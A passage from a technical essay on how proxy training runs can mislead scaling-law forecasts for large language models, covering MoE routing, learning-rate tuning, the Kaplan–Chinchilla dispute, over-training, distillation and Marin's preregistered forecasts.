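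Small runs and the target run can differ even when their activation ratio is the same. A small model that picks 1 of 48 experts has the same ratio as Marin's 8 of 384, apart from the shared experts, but its router has only 48 options per token in each layer, while Marin's has about 10^16 combinations. Load balancing can also differ. Tian and colleagues found that when a router spreads tokens unevenly, the model performs worse and the best design has fewer, larger experts. If a router balances well in small runs but not in the target run, the granularity chosen in the small runs will be too fine for the target run.

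Uneven routing can also cause a model to drop tokens. A large MoE spreads its experts over many processors, and some training systems reserve a fixed amount of space for each expert's tokens. If that space holds 25% more tokens than the average expert receives, and a popular expert is assigned 50% more than the average, one-sixth of the tokens assigned to that expert will not fit and will skip it. A small model that fits on a few processors can avoid such limits, so its loss will not include the effect of dropped tokens.

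Repeated text in the target run can make any forecast too optimistic, and the problem is probably bigger for an MoE. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that MoE models overfit to repeated data more than dense models do.

Some design errors have no visible effect until a model is large. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience with training, gives the example of expert-choice routing, in which experts choose tokens instead of the other way round. In a naive version, each expert compares all the tokens in a passage and takes those with the highest scores. Whether it accepts an early token then depends on later ones, which leaks a little information about the text the model is supposed to predict. According to the essay, small models often lack the capacity to exploit this leak, while large ones learn to exploit it, and their training collapses.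 A scaling curve fitted to the small models would not predict that collapse.

Marin's team looked for hidden faults by running many tests before launch. Dial reports that without a penalty on very large output scores, the loss blew up, but only in models trained unusually long for their size. The project's two previous MoE runs had finished within 1% of their target losses, which Dial gives as a reason for staying close to their design.

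### Attention and looped layers

The attention layers can also change between generations. Marin and Trinity both alternate between global attention, in which a token can draw on all earlier text, and local attention, which covers only a recent window and takes less compute. In Marin, three in every four attention layers are local, with a window of 2,048 tokens. The model began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and ended on sequences of about 65,000, so the window covered up to half of a sequence at first but only about 3% of the longest ones. Proxy runs on short sequences would show little of any loss in performance that local attention causes on long documents, and a change in the ratio of local to global layers could affect the target more than it affects those runs.

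For looped models, Chen and colleagues tested such extrapolation by fitting three laws to dense models with up to eight passes through the repeated layers, then predicting the loss with 16 passes. The law in which each pass adds as much capacity as new layers would was off by 0.26. The law in which the gains shrink but never stop was off by 0.03, and the law in which they approach a limit was off by 0.01. When they held out a model size instead, the errors were 0.11, 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. The law with a limit predicted well in both tests, but all of these models had at most 1 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about runs hundreds of times larger.

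## Changes in training length, learning-rate schedule and tuning

Developers cannot keep every setting the same between small and large runs, even if they want to leave the recipe unchanged. The best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow. The best batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update, usually rises. A learning rate that suits a model of 10 million parameters may be far too high for one of 10 billion, and a schedule planned for a trillion tokens does not suit a run that ends after one billion. Developers therefore have to use the same rule for choosing these settings at every scale.

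### Rules for choosing the settings

Greg Yang and colleagues designed one such rule, maximal update parametrization, to keep the best learning rate constant as a network gets wider. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. With Adam, the usual optimizer, an update changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width, so in a layer ten times as wide the changes can add up to an effect ten times as large. The rule compensates by dividing the learning rate of such layers by ten, with matching adjustments to the initial weights. A developer can then tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and use the same value for a wide one.

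The alternative is to tune several small models, fit a curve to the best values and extrapolate it, as the Marin project does for its learning rates. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tuned models of 5 million to 108 million parameters and found that, approximately,

batch size ∝ N^(2/3) and learning rate ∝ N^(−1/3)

One set of fitted curves implies that a model with 1,000 times as many parameters should have a batch 100 times as large and a learning rate one-tenth as high. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already fitted similar curves. The two sets agree well on batch size, but their learning rates differ by a factor of two to three, so teams that follow much the same procedure can end up with different rules.

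### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

The best-known case of small runs misleading developers came from settings that stayed fixed when they should have changed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters to work out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that both should grow as about C^0.5. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer following the first rule would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text, while one following the second would increase both about 32 times.

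Porian and colleagues say the first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. As the table shows, these models were trained on much less text for their size than Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test the second rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
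| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same compute, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. By the refitted Chinchilla law, their losses differ by only about 0.026. An almost identical loss difference changed the score by 10 points in the earlier worked example.

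The first rule used compute less efficiently as models grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the second rule was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google.

### Why the small runs misled

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule in Kaplan's runs, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it towards the end (decay). Much of the final improvement in loss comes during the decay. Kaplan's runs followed one schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, so a model that had seen 10 billion tokens was still close to its full learning rate. Its loss was therefore higher than it would have been if the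 schedule had ended there.

To test this explanation, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup with more than 900 training runs and corrected one feature at a time. For each version, they fitted a curve of the best model size against compute and extrapolated it to the compute used for Chinchilla.

| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
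| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the network's final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The learning-rate warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens, so its training would have ended with the learning rate at 6% of its intended peak. The batch size was also fixed, at about 500,000 tokens, which left the small models with only a few hundred updates.

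Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length hardly changed the exponent, although Hoffmann and colleagues thought this correction was essential. The last row reproduces their result without any decay, so their explanation for their rule was mostly wrong, though the rule itself was right.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token of the vocabulary. This table grows more slowly than the rest of the network, roughly as

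N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the table. At about 10 million such parameters, the table makes up half the model; at 10 billion, it makes up about 1%. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's own law, left out the embeddings and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.74 without the embeddings and 0.49 with them.

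The two explanations differ partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's team first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the fixed batch size. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted figure, while Porian and colleagues began by reproducing the unadjusted one. Porian's experiments also used about 1,000 times as much compute as Pearce and Song's, so their evidence about warm-up and tuning is hard to dismiss.

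All of these faults fade as models grow, because the output layer becomes a small part of the network, 1.6 billion tokens becomes a reasonable warm-up, and the exact optimizer settings matter less. Kaplan's team applied the same settings to every model, so the recipe looked constant, but those settings handicapped the small models much more than the large ones, which can distort a forecast.

### How poor tuning bends a forecast

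Settings that hurt the performance of only the smallest models usually make the loss forecast too optimistic. In the earlier invented example, the reducible loss was 0.79 in the smallest proxy run, 0.71 in the largest and 0.50 in the target. If poor tuning raises only the smallest run's loss, by 0.03, a curve through the two proxy runs has an exponent of 0.066 instead of 0.050. The forecast for the target's total loss is then 2.25 instead of 2.30. On the steep test curve from that example, the developer would expect a score of 81% and get 62.5%.

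An error of 0.03 is modest compared with the effect of tuning in Porian's experiments, where shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 but barely helped the largest ones. Unlike the untuned losses, the tuned losses also followed a simple curve that extrapolated well. A poor fit to a scaling law may therefore be a sign that the proxy runs were poorly tuned.

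Small models can need a lot of tuning. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, an accurate scaling law appeared only with 256 configurations per size. For each run, the researchers drew seven settings at random, including the learning rate, batch size and length of warm-up. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, checked their choices on models of 67 million and 134 million parameters, and kept models of 268 million for the final test.

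Small models need this many tries because good settings are rare for them. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Even a configuration this close to the best may not be good enough for a forecast, because 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.3 nats per token, about ten times the effect of the new recipe in the worked example.

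The figure of 256 is probably higher than most developers need. Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates from a range spanning a factor of 10,000, so many of their tries were bound to perform badly. A team that already knows roughly which settings work can search a much narrower range. The OLMo ladder gave useful forecasts with only 16 proxy runs. The search also takes little compute, since training one 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

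Other choices had a smaller effect on whether a law appeared, though some greatly improved its accuracy. Tuning separately for each training length halved the squared error on the 268-million-parameter models, and adding learning-rate decay reduced it by 98%. Porian and colleagues' result concerned the best division of compute between model size and data, so it does not conflict with this finding. They also found that decay lowers the loss, and that the benefit grows with compute. A developer who skipped decay in the proxy runs to save money but used it in the target run would forecast too high a loss.

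Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all produced reasonable scaling laws, although the choice of count had considerably changed Kaplan's advice on model size. A law can predict loss well even if it is a poor guide to how large the next model should be, as long as the forecaster counts parameters the same way throughout. Outsiders often can't check this, since 15 of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed don't explain how the researchers counted parameters or compute.

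Long extrapolations are risky even with careful tuning. Lourie's largest test models had about 8 times as many parameters as the largest models used for fitting, and the researchers warn that small errors compound over longer distances. Porian's team fitted a curve to the best loss from its tuned runs at each level of compute, then fitted it again with one and with two more data points. At 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, the three curves differ by less than 0.05. Extended to Chinchilla's compute, about 7,000 times as much, they give losses of 2.40, 2.29 and 2.25. Adding the two points lowered the estimate of the irreducible loss from 2.01 to 1.68.

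### Training longer than the Chinchilla ratio

Training length is also part of the recipe, and developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. This practice, called over-training, uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given loss but produces a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B on about 1,900.

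A forecast based on compute alone fails if the ratio of training tokens to parameters changes between the test runs and the final run. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.02, while a model trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter should reach 1.97. A developer who fitted a compute-only law to test runs at 20 tokens per parameter would therefore forecast a loss 0.05 too low for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is equivalent to overstating its compute more than fivefold.

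Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, showed that forecasters can correct for this. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss at each ratio followed a straight line, and the lines were parallel. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, the law is

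L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))/C^η

The exponent η does not depend on M, so over-training changes the level of the compute-to-loss curve and not its slope.

The researchers fitted this law to five runs. Four trained models of between 11 million and 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained another 11-million-parameter model on 320 tokens per parameter. The law predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. However, its ratio of tokens to parameters was only twice the highest ratio in those runs, so the result is weak evidence about ratios as high as Llama 3 8B's.

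Predicting task scores was harder. The forecast for the over-trained model's average error rate over 17 tasks was off by 3.6% of the true rate. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the forecast was off by only 0.05%, but only when the fit from loss to task error included a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Without that model, it was off by 10.6%. Forecasts for individual tasks were much worse. The predicted error rate on HellaSwag, for example, was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

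Very short runs are also a poor basis for forecasts. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained at 5 tokens per parameter did not fit the trend. Lourie and colleagues discarded their two shortest training lengths, which were at most about 10 tokens per parameter, because doing so noticeably improved the forecasts.

The Chinchilla formula may be too simple for large changes in training length, because it adds the effects of model size and data without any interaction between them. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula that restores the kind of interaction Kaplan's team had used. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was 2.6 times as large when extrapolating to more data as within the fitted range. The newer formula more than halved that extrapolation error, but it was hardly better than the Chinchilla formula when both model size and data were far outside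 the fitted range.

### Repeated data

Long training can exhaust the supply of good text, so the model sees some of it several times. The Chinchilla law treats every token as new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that help with other text. Forecasts without such a penalty can be too optimistic, as they were in the InfoLaw experiments.

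In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found that held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. A developer who measured the effect of a few repeats and drew a straight line to many could predict the wrong direction of change. The researchers also expressed the damage from repeated text as an equivalent loss of compute, using a scaling law fitted to runs without repetition.

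Proxy runs can easily hide the effects of repeating data. Suppose a developer has 3 trillion tokens of text and plans to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion, or five passes through the data. A proxy run on 2 billion tokens from the same collection would repeat almost nothing. To imitate the target run, the developer has to restrict the proxy to a small enough subset of the text that it also makes five passes.

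### Effects that appear only after fine-tuning

Gadre and colleagues leave open how much over-training helps after developers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of examples such as instructions and good answers. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which it hurts. They fine-tuned two snapshots of the Allen Institute's OLMo-1B on instructions, one taken after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and the other after 3 trillion. The second did over 2% worse on several standard tests. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to later changes, so the same fine-tuning destroys more of what the model has learned.

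Both snapshots came from one run, so they differed in learning-rate stage as well as amount of training, and this comparison alone can't separate the two. If the effect is general, a forecast of pretraining loss will miss it, because the loss can keep improving while the fine-tuned model gets worse. To detect it, a developer would have to train the proxy models for as long, relative to their size, as the target model, and then fine-tune them too.

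### Matching the target, and what it costs

The safest proxy runs therefore match the target's ratio of tokens to parameters, its number of passes through the data and the shape of its learning-rate schedule. For the 8-billion-parameter target above, a proxy with 100 million parameters would need about 190 billion tokens, or five passes through a pool of 38 billion. This would take 95 times as much compute as training the same proxy at the Chinchilla ratio.

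Developers can save compute by matching the target's training length only in the smallest models and using the results to fit the effect of M, as Gadre and colleagues did. Their single long run accounted for about 1% of the compute behind their loss forecast. This approach assumes that over-training has the same effect at every model size, which is less certain when data repeats. Kaplan and colleagues found that overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. This quantity falls when model and dataset grow in proportion. By that rule, five passes over the data would harm the target less than they harm a matched proxy, so even a matched proxy could make the forecast too pessimistic.

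## Distillation: when one of the models learned from a stronger one

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. If only the proxy or only the target had a teacher, the proxy run can mislead forecasters even when it matches the target run's length, schedule and number of passes through the data. Developers long used distillation mainly to compress finished models, but some now use it throughout pretraining.

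In ordinary pretraining, the model sees one correct next token at each position. If the text reads "I work at the hospital", the model learns only that "hospital" came next. A teacher might give "hospital" a probability of 40%, "gym" 30% and "restaurant" 20%, and the student can learn from all of these numbers at once. Its training loss is usually a weighted average of the two signals:

loss = (1 − α) × (−log q(correct token)) + α × (−sum over all tokens of p(token) × log q(token))

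Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and α is the weight on the teacher. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 models learned from a sample of 256 tokens per position instead of the whole vocabulary of 262,000.

### What the student's compute leaves out

The formula C = 6ND covers only the student's own training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add the teacher's share. In simplified form, the total is

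C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The second term is the cost of the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is the cost of training the teacher.

Counting only the student's own training can leave out most of the compute, as with Google's Gemma 2 9B model. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training this model on 8 trillion tokens, apparently with the family's 27B model as its teacher. The student's training took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOPs. Generating the teacher's predictions took about the same amount, and training the teacher on 13 trillion tokens took 2.1 × 10^24. The total is about seven times the compute for the student's training alone.

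How much of the teacher's cost a developer should count depends on the purpose. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Distilled Pretraining* that developers can save the teacher's predictions while training it, or compute them on cheaper hardware. A teacher that already exists may cost the student's developer almost nothing. But a forecaster who enters only the student's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) into an ordinary scaling law will underestimate its performance. In a test by the Gemma team, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3% on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7% with a 7B teacher.

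### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge's team trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, with the students learning only from the teacher's probabilities (α = 1). They found that the student's loss follows

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L_alone))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) × (A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters, apart from N_S and D_S, are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training length do not appear separately, because they affect the student's loss only through L_T. The law predicted student losses to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it.

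Everything after L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. A better teacher lowers L_T but is harder to imitate, so the shortfall grows. For example, if L_T falls from 2.30 to 2.10 but the shortfall grows from 0.20 to 0.45, the student's loss rises from 2.50 to 2.55. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

*Ministral 3* (2026), from the French developer Mistral, reports that models distilled from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model, did better after pretraining than models distilled from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. But in post-training, the stronger model was the better teacher.

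The law also shows that if the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain number of tokens, after which ordinary training catches up. This threshold is higher for larger students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss.

A forecaster therefore can't treat distillation as a fixed compute multiplier. Short proxy runs may show a gain that a very long target run would not have. Using the same teacher at every size doesn't keep the recipe constant, because the best teacher for a large student is stronger than the best one for a small student. A teacher chosen to suit the target may be too strong for the proxies, and a forecast based on them would then understate the teacher's benefit to the target.

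Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found signs of this in test scores. They paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers. A teacher of 8 billion parameters raised the student's average score 4.3% above its score without a teacher if the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but only 2.8% if it had trained on 300 billion. Some teachers weaker than the student also helped, as long as the student learned mostly from the real text. A developer's largest model can therefore have a teacher too, such as its predecessor.

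### Different abilities at similar loss

Lu and Liu's results also show a limit of the distillation law. When students learned mostly from the teacher, the teacher's loss alone predicted the students' loss on new text from their own training collection, as the law says. It predicted their loss on other text and their test scores much less well. The law can therefore replace the compute-to-loss curve, but the loss-to-task curve may still shift.

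One 8B student, distilled from a 3.8B model, did slightly worse on text like its training data than a model trained without a teacher, with a loss about 0.006 higher. On eleven other text collections, its loss was about 0.05 lower on average, and its test scores were a little under one point higher, a relative gain of 1.8%. A developer who measured loss only on text like the training data would have missed this improvement.

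Goyal and colleagues found larger differences in two abilities that most loss-to-task curves don't measure. The first is finding a correct answer in several attempts. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, with and without Llama 3.1 8B as a teacher. On GSM8K, both did about equally well with a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the distilled model solved 27% of the problems and the ordinary one 23%. When the researchers gave the teacher 90% of the weight, the distilled model did better with 16 attempts than an ordinary model trained on twice as much data.

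They explain this with a question that has two possible answers, one correct 55% of the time and the other 45% (the percentages are invented). A model that always gives the first answer is right 55% of the time, however often it tries. A model that picks between the two at random is right only 50% of the time on one attempt, but its chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.5^16, or almost 100%. The teacher's probabilities show the student which other answers are plausible, so the student's attempts are more varied.

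The second ability is in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt. This often requires the student to copy one particular word, and a teacher that is slightly unsure only adds noise. To test this, the researchers trained an 8B teacher on a trillion tokens and 1B students on up to the same trillion. The distilled students' advantage shrank as training went on, and by the end they did worse than models trained without a teacher at finding a fact in a long text and at answering from a text that contradicted common knowledge. A developer who measured these skills in short proxy runs would have wrongly predicted that distillation would improve them. Ignoring the teacher on the 15% of tokens where it was most certain recovered part of the lost performance.

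Both comparisons use equal amounts of data, and the first also compares models with similar single-attempt scores, but neither compares models at equal loss, so they are only indirect evidence that the loss-to-task curve shifts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, which suggests that the shift would differ between reasoning tests and factual recall tests.

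### Lines through partly distilled families

If the proxies had no teacher and the target has one, the forecast will usually be too low. In the Gemma team's 2B test, a perfect forecast for the model without a teacher would have been 7.4 points below the distilled model's average. The team also found that a distilled model with 400 million parameters had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17, the same as an ordinary model with 1 billion.

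In the opposite case, a developer distils the small members of a family but trains the largest without a teacher. Suppose that without teachers, the family's scores would rise by 10 points with every fourfold increase in size, from 40% at 1B to 70% at 64B. The table gives two invented examples of how distilling the 1B and 4B models could change a straight-line forecast.

| | 1B | 4B | 16B | Forecast for 16B from the two smaller models | Forecast for 64B from all three |
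|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Teacher adds 9 points at 1B, 3 at 4B | 49 | 53 | 60 | 57 | 65 |
| Teacher adds 6 points to both | 46 | 56 | 60 | 66 | 68 |

A line through all three models is too flat in both cases and underestimates the 64B model, by 5 points in the first case and 2 in the second. A line through just the two distilled models underestimates the 16B model only if the teacher helps the smaller student more. If the teacher helps both students equally, it raises the whole line, and the forecast is too high.

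Experiments suggest that either can happen. In the Gemma team's tests with a 7B teacher, distillation reduced loss at least as much at 1 billion parameters as at 200 million. With Lu and Liu's 8B teacher, distillation improved perplexity on the training collection by 3.9% for a 1.7B student, 2.8% for a 3.8B student and 0.8% for an 8B student. The line therefore probably flattens most when some students are nearly as large as their teacher.

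### Families with distilled members

Gemma 2 is the clearest real case, because Google's report states that the 2B and 9B models were distilled from a teacher and the 27B was not. The 2B, 9B and 27B models averaged 48.7%, 64.9% and 69.4% on 17 benchmarks. A straight line through the two distilled models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of their own compute, predicts 74.5% for the 27B, about 5 points too high. This matches the last row of the invented example, but the missing teacher may not be the cause, since scores also rise more slowly as they approach 100%.

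The three Ministral 3 models, with 3B, 8B and 14B parameters, began as cut-down versions of Mistral Small 3.1 and also learned from it. Mistral made the 14B model by removing the less important layers and dimensions of the 24B parent, trained it with the parent as teacher, and repeated the process for the smaller sizes. Mistral trained the models on only 1 to 3 trillion tokens, so their own training compute leaves out even more of what went into them than Gemma's does. The table extends a line through the three students' results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, to the parent's size.

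| Test | 3B | 8B | 14B | Line extended to 24B | Parent, 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.1 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| MBPP (writing code) | 63.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 70.7 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 21.9 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 32.1 | 34.4 |

The line is 13 points too high for mathematics and 2 points too low on one of the two recall tests. Even the 3B student beats its parent at mathematics. The students may have trained on more mathematical text, so distillation may not explain the whole gap. But Mistral found that a post-trained teacher greatly improved a student's mathematics and code while hardly affecting its knowledge.

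Goyal and colleagues cite Meta's announcements that it used distillation in pretraining Llama 3.2 and that Llama 4 Maverick learned from the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models learned from the flagships during post-training. Distillation therefore affects a fit to the finished chat models but not a fit to the base models.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also credits distillation for its cheap small models. The 4B and 8B versions scored almost the same on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025 (46.6% and 45.9%), although the 8B was 4.5 points ahead on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Distillation could explain the similar AIME scores, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

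Some disclosures leave it unclear whether a model was distilled. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states, in its entry for the models that Gemma 4 depends on, that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. That would also be true of a student trained from scratch on a teacher's probabilities.

### Synthetic text as hidden distillation

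A developer can also distil a model without running a teacher during training, by having the teacher write some of the training text. If the teacher picks each token according to its probabilities p, and the student then trains on the text in the ordinary way, the student's average loss is

−sum over all tokens of p(token) × log q(token)

This is the teacher's part of the distillation loss. Each written token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution p, so the signal is noisier, and developers usually filter the text. The student still learns from the teacher's predictions, but the scaling law counts the tokens in D as if people had written them.

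The amount of model-written training text can be large. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and earlier Qwen2.5 models generated "trillions" of them, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Even 2 trillion would be over 5% of the total. Qwen2.5 models also extracted and cleaned up trillions more tokens from PDF documents that people had written. In a later training stage of about 5 trillion tokens, Alibaba raised the shares of synthetic text, science, code and reasoning.

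If the proxy runs draw on the same corpus as the final run in the same proportions, they train on the same synthetic text, and the forecast can still hold. It becomes less reliable if the developer adds new synthetic text after the proxy runs. Extending a trend from one generation of models to the next is also risky, because each generation may learn from text written by a stronger model, and the forecaster may then attribute the resulting gains to compute or better algorithms.

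It is hard to tell how much synthetic text contributed to Qwen3. The 14B base model performed about as well as Qwen2.5's 32B, but Alibaba had also doubled the number of training tokens, so the two models took similar amounts of compute. The Qwen3 models did even better in science, mathematics and code. Alibaba used specialized Qwen2.5 models to write training text for mathematics and code, but it also increased the share of other text on all three subjects, so its results do not separate the teachers' contribution from that of the new data mixture.

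## A public test: Marin's forecasts registered in advance

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers who compared a forecast with a result they already had. A preregistered forecast is a harder test because nobody can adjust the fit after seeing the result. Marin, an open project, registers forecasts for its big runs and streams the training curves live. David Hall and Percy Liang created Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit.

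The team improvised its first two large models. Marin started the 8B run without fully knowing the best way to train the model, and did not plan the later phases of data in advance. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that for the 32B model the team "yolo'd the hypers", meaning that it guessed the hyperparameters. The loss kept jumping, and the team had to alter the attention layers partway through. Its later runs came with forecasts:

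| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest model | 25B, dense | 628 billion | 1 × 10^23 | Final loss | Within 0.2% |
| 129B MoE | 129B, 16B active | 1 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | Final loss of 2.252 | Lower, by less than 1% |
| Snowball MoE | 67B, 2B active | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Final loss | Within 1% |
| 535B MoE | 535B, 23B active | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 (planned) | Score on Paloma | On course two weeks after launch |

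### Delphi: one recipe over a 300-fold extrapolation

With Delphi, published in May 2026, the team replaced guesswork with a rule that turns a compute budget into a complete model design. Every Delphi model has the same dense architecture, taken from Alibaba's Qwen 3, the same tokenizer, and the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. The learning rate changes with scale, but by a fixed formula. One factor in it depends on T, the number of training tokens:

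(2.5 billion / T)^0.3

For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor is 0.19, so it alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of the value for 2.5 billion tokens. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of most weight matrices at its starting value. The team therefore doesn't need weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights during training, and has one fewer setting to carry over from small models to large ones.

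At each compute budget, from 3 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards, the team trained models of several sizes to find the one with the lowest loss. Some of these models were necessarily badly balanced, such as Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which was trained on only about one token per parameter. The team then fitted a scaling law to the small runs and used it to predict the final loss of the 25B model. According to Marin's model card for the 25B run, the forecast was accurate to within 0.2%, based on runs that used 300 times less compute.

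That forecast was very accurate. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, changing such a model's compute by 11% would change its loss by about as much as the forecast's error. But Delphi tests only extrapolation, since the recipe stayed the same from the smallest model to the largest.

The team also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in two steps like those of the OLMo ladder. It first extrapolated a smooth measure, which was the log-probability of each answer choice for MMLU and bits per byte for the other two tests. Below about 10^21 FLOPs, scores stay near chance even while this measure improves, so the team could not use the small Delphi models to work out the S-shaped curve for the second step. It fitted that curve to a pool of models from outside Delphi instead.

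So only the second half of the forecast crossed from one recipe to another. The risk is smaller than with a curve based on general loss, because the smooth measure already comes from the test questions. But two models can give the correct answers the same average probability and still get different numbers of questions right.

Marin's model card gives the forecast error for loss but not for the three tests. The nearest substitute is the standard curve that van Adrichem and colleagues fitted to smaller Delphi models, which missed the largest one's GSM8K score by 12 points. They extrapolated accuracy directly instead of using Marin's two steps, so their error doesn't show that Marin's own forecast was wrong. It does show that forecasts of loss and test scores can differ greatly in accuracy within one family of models with a constant recipe. The loss forecast was almost exact over a 300-fold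 extrapolation, while the forecast of mathematics scores was far off over a tenfold one.

### The 129B run: a new architecture at the same compute

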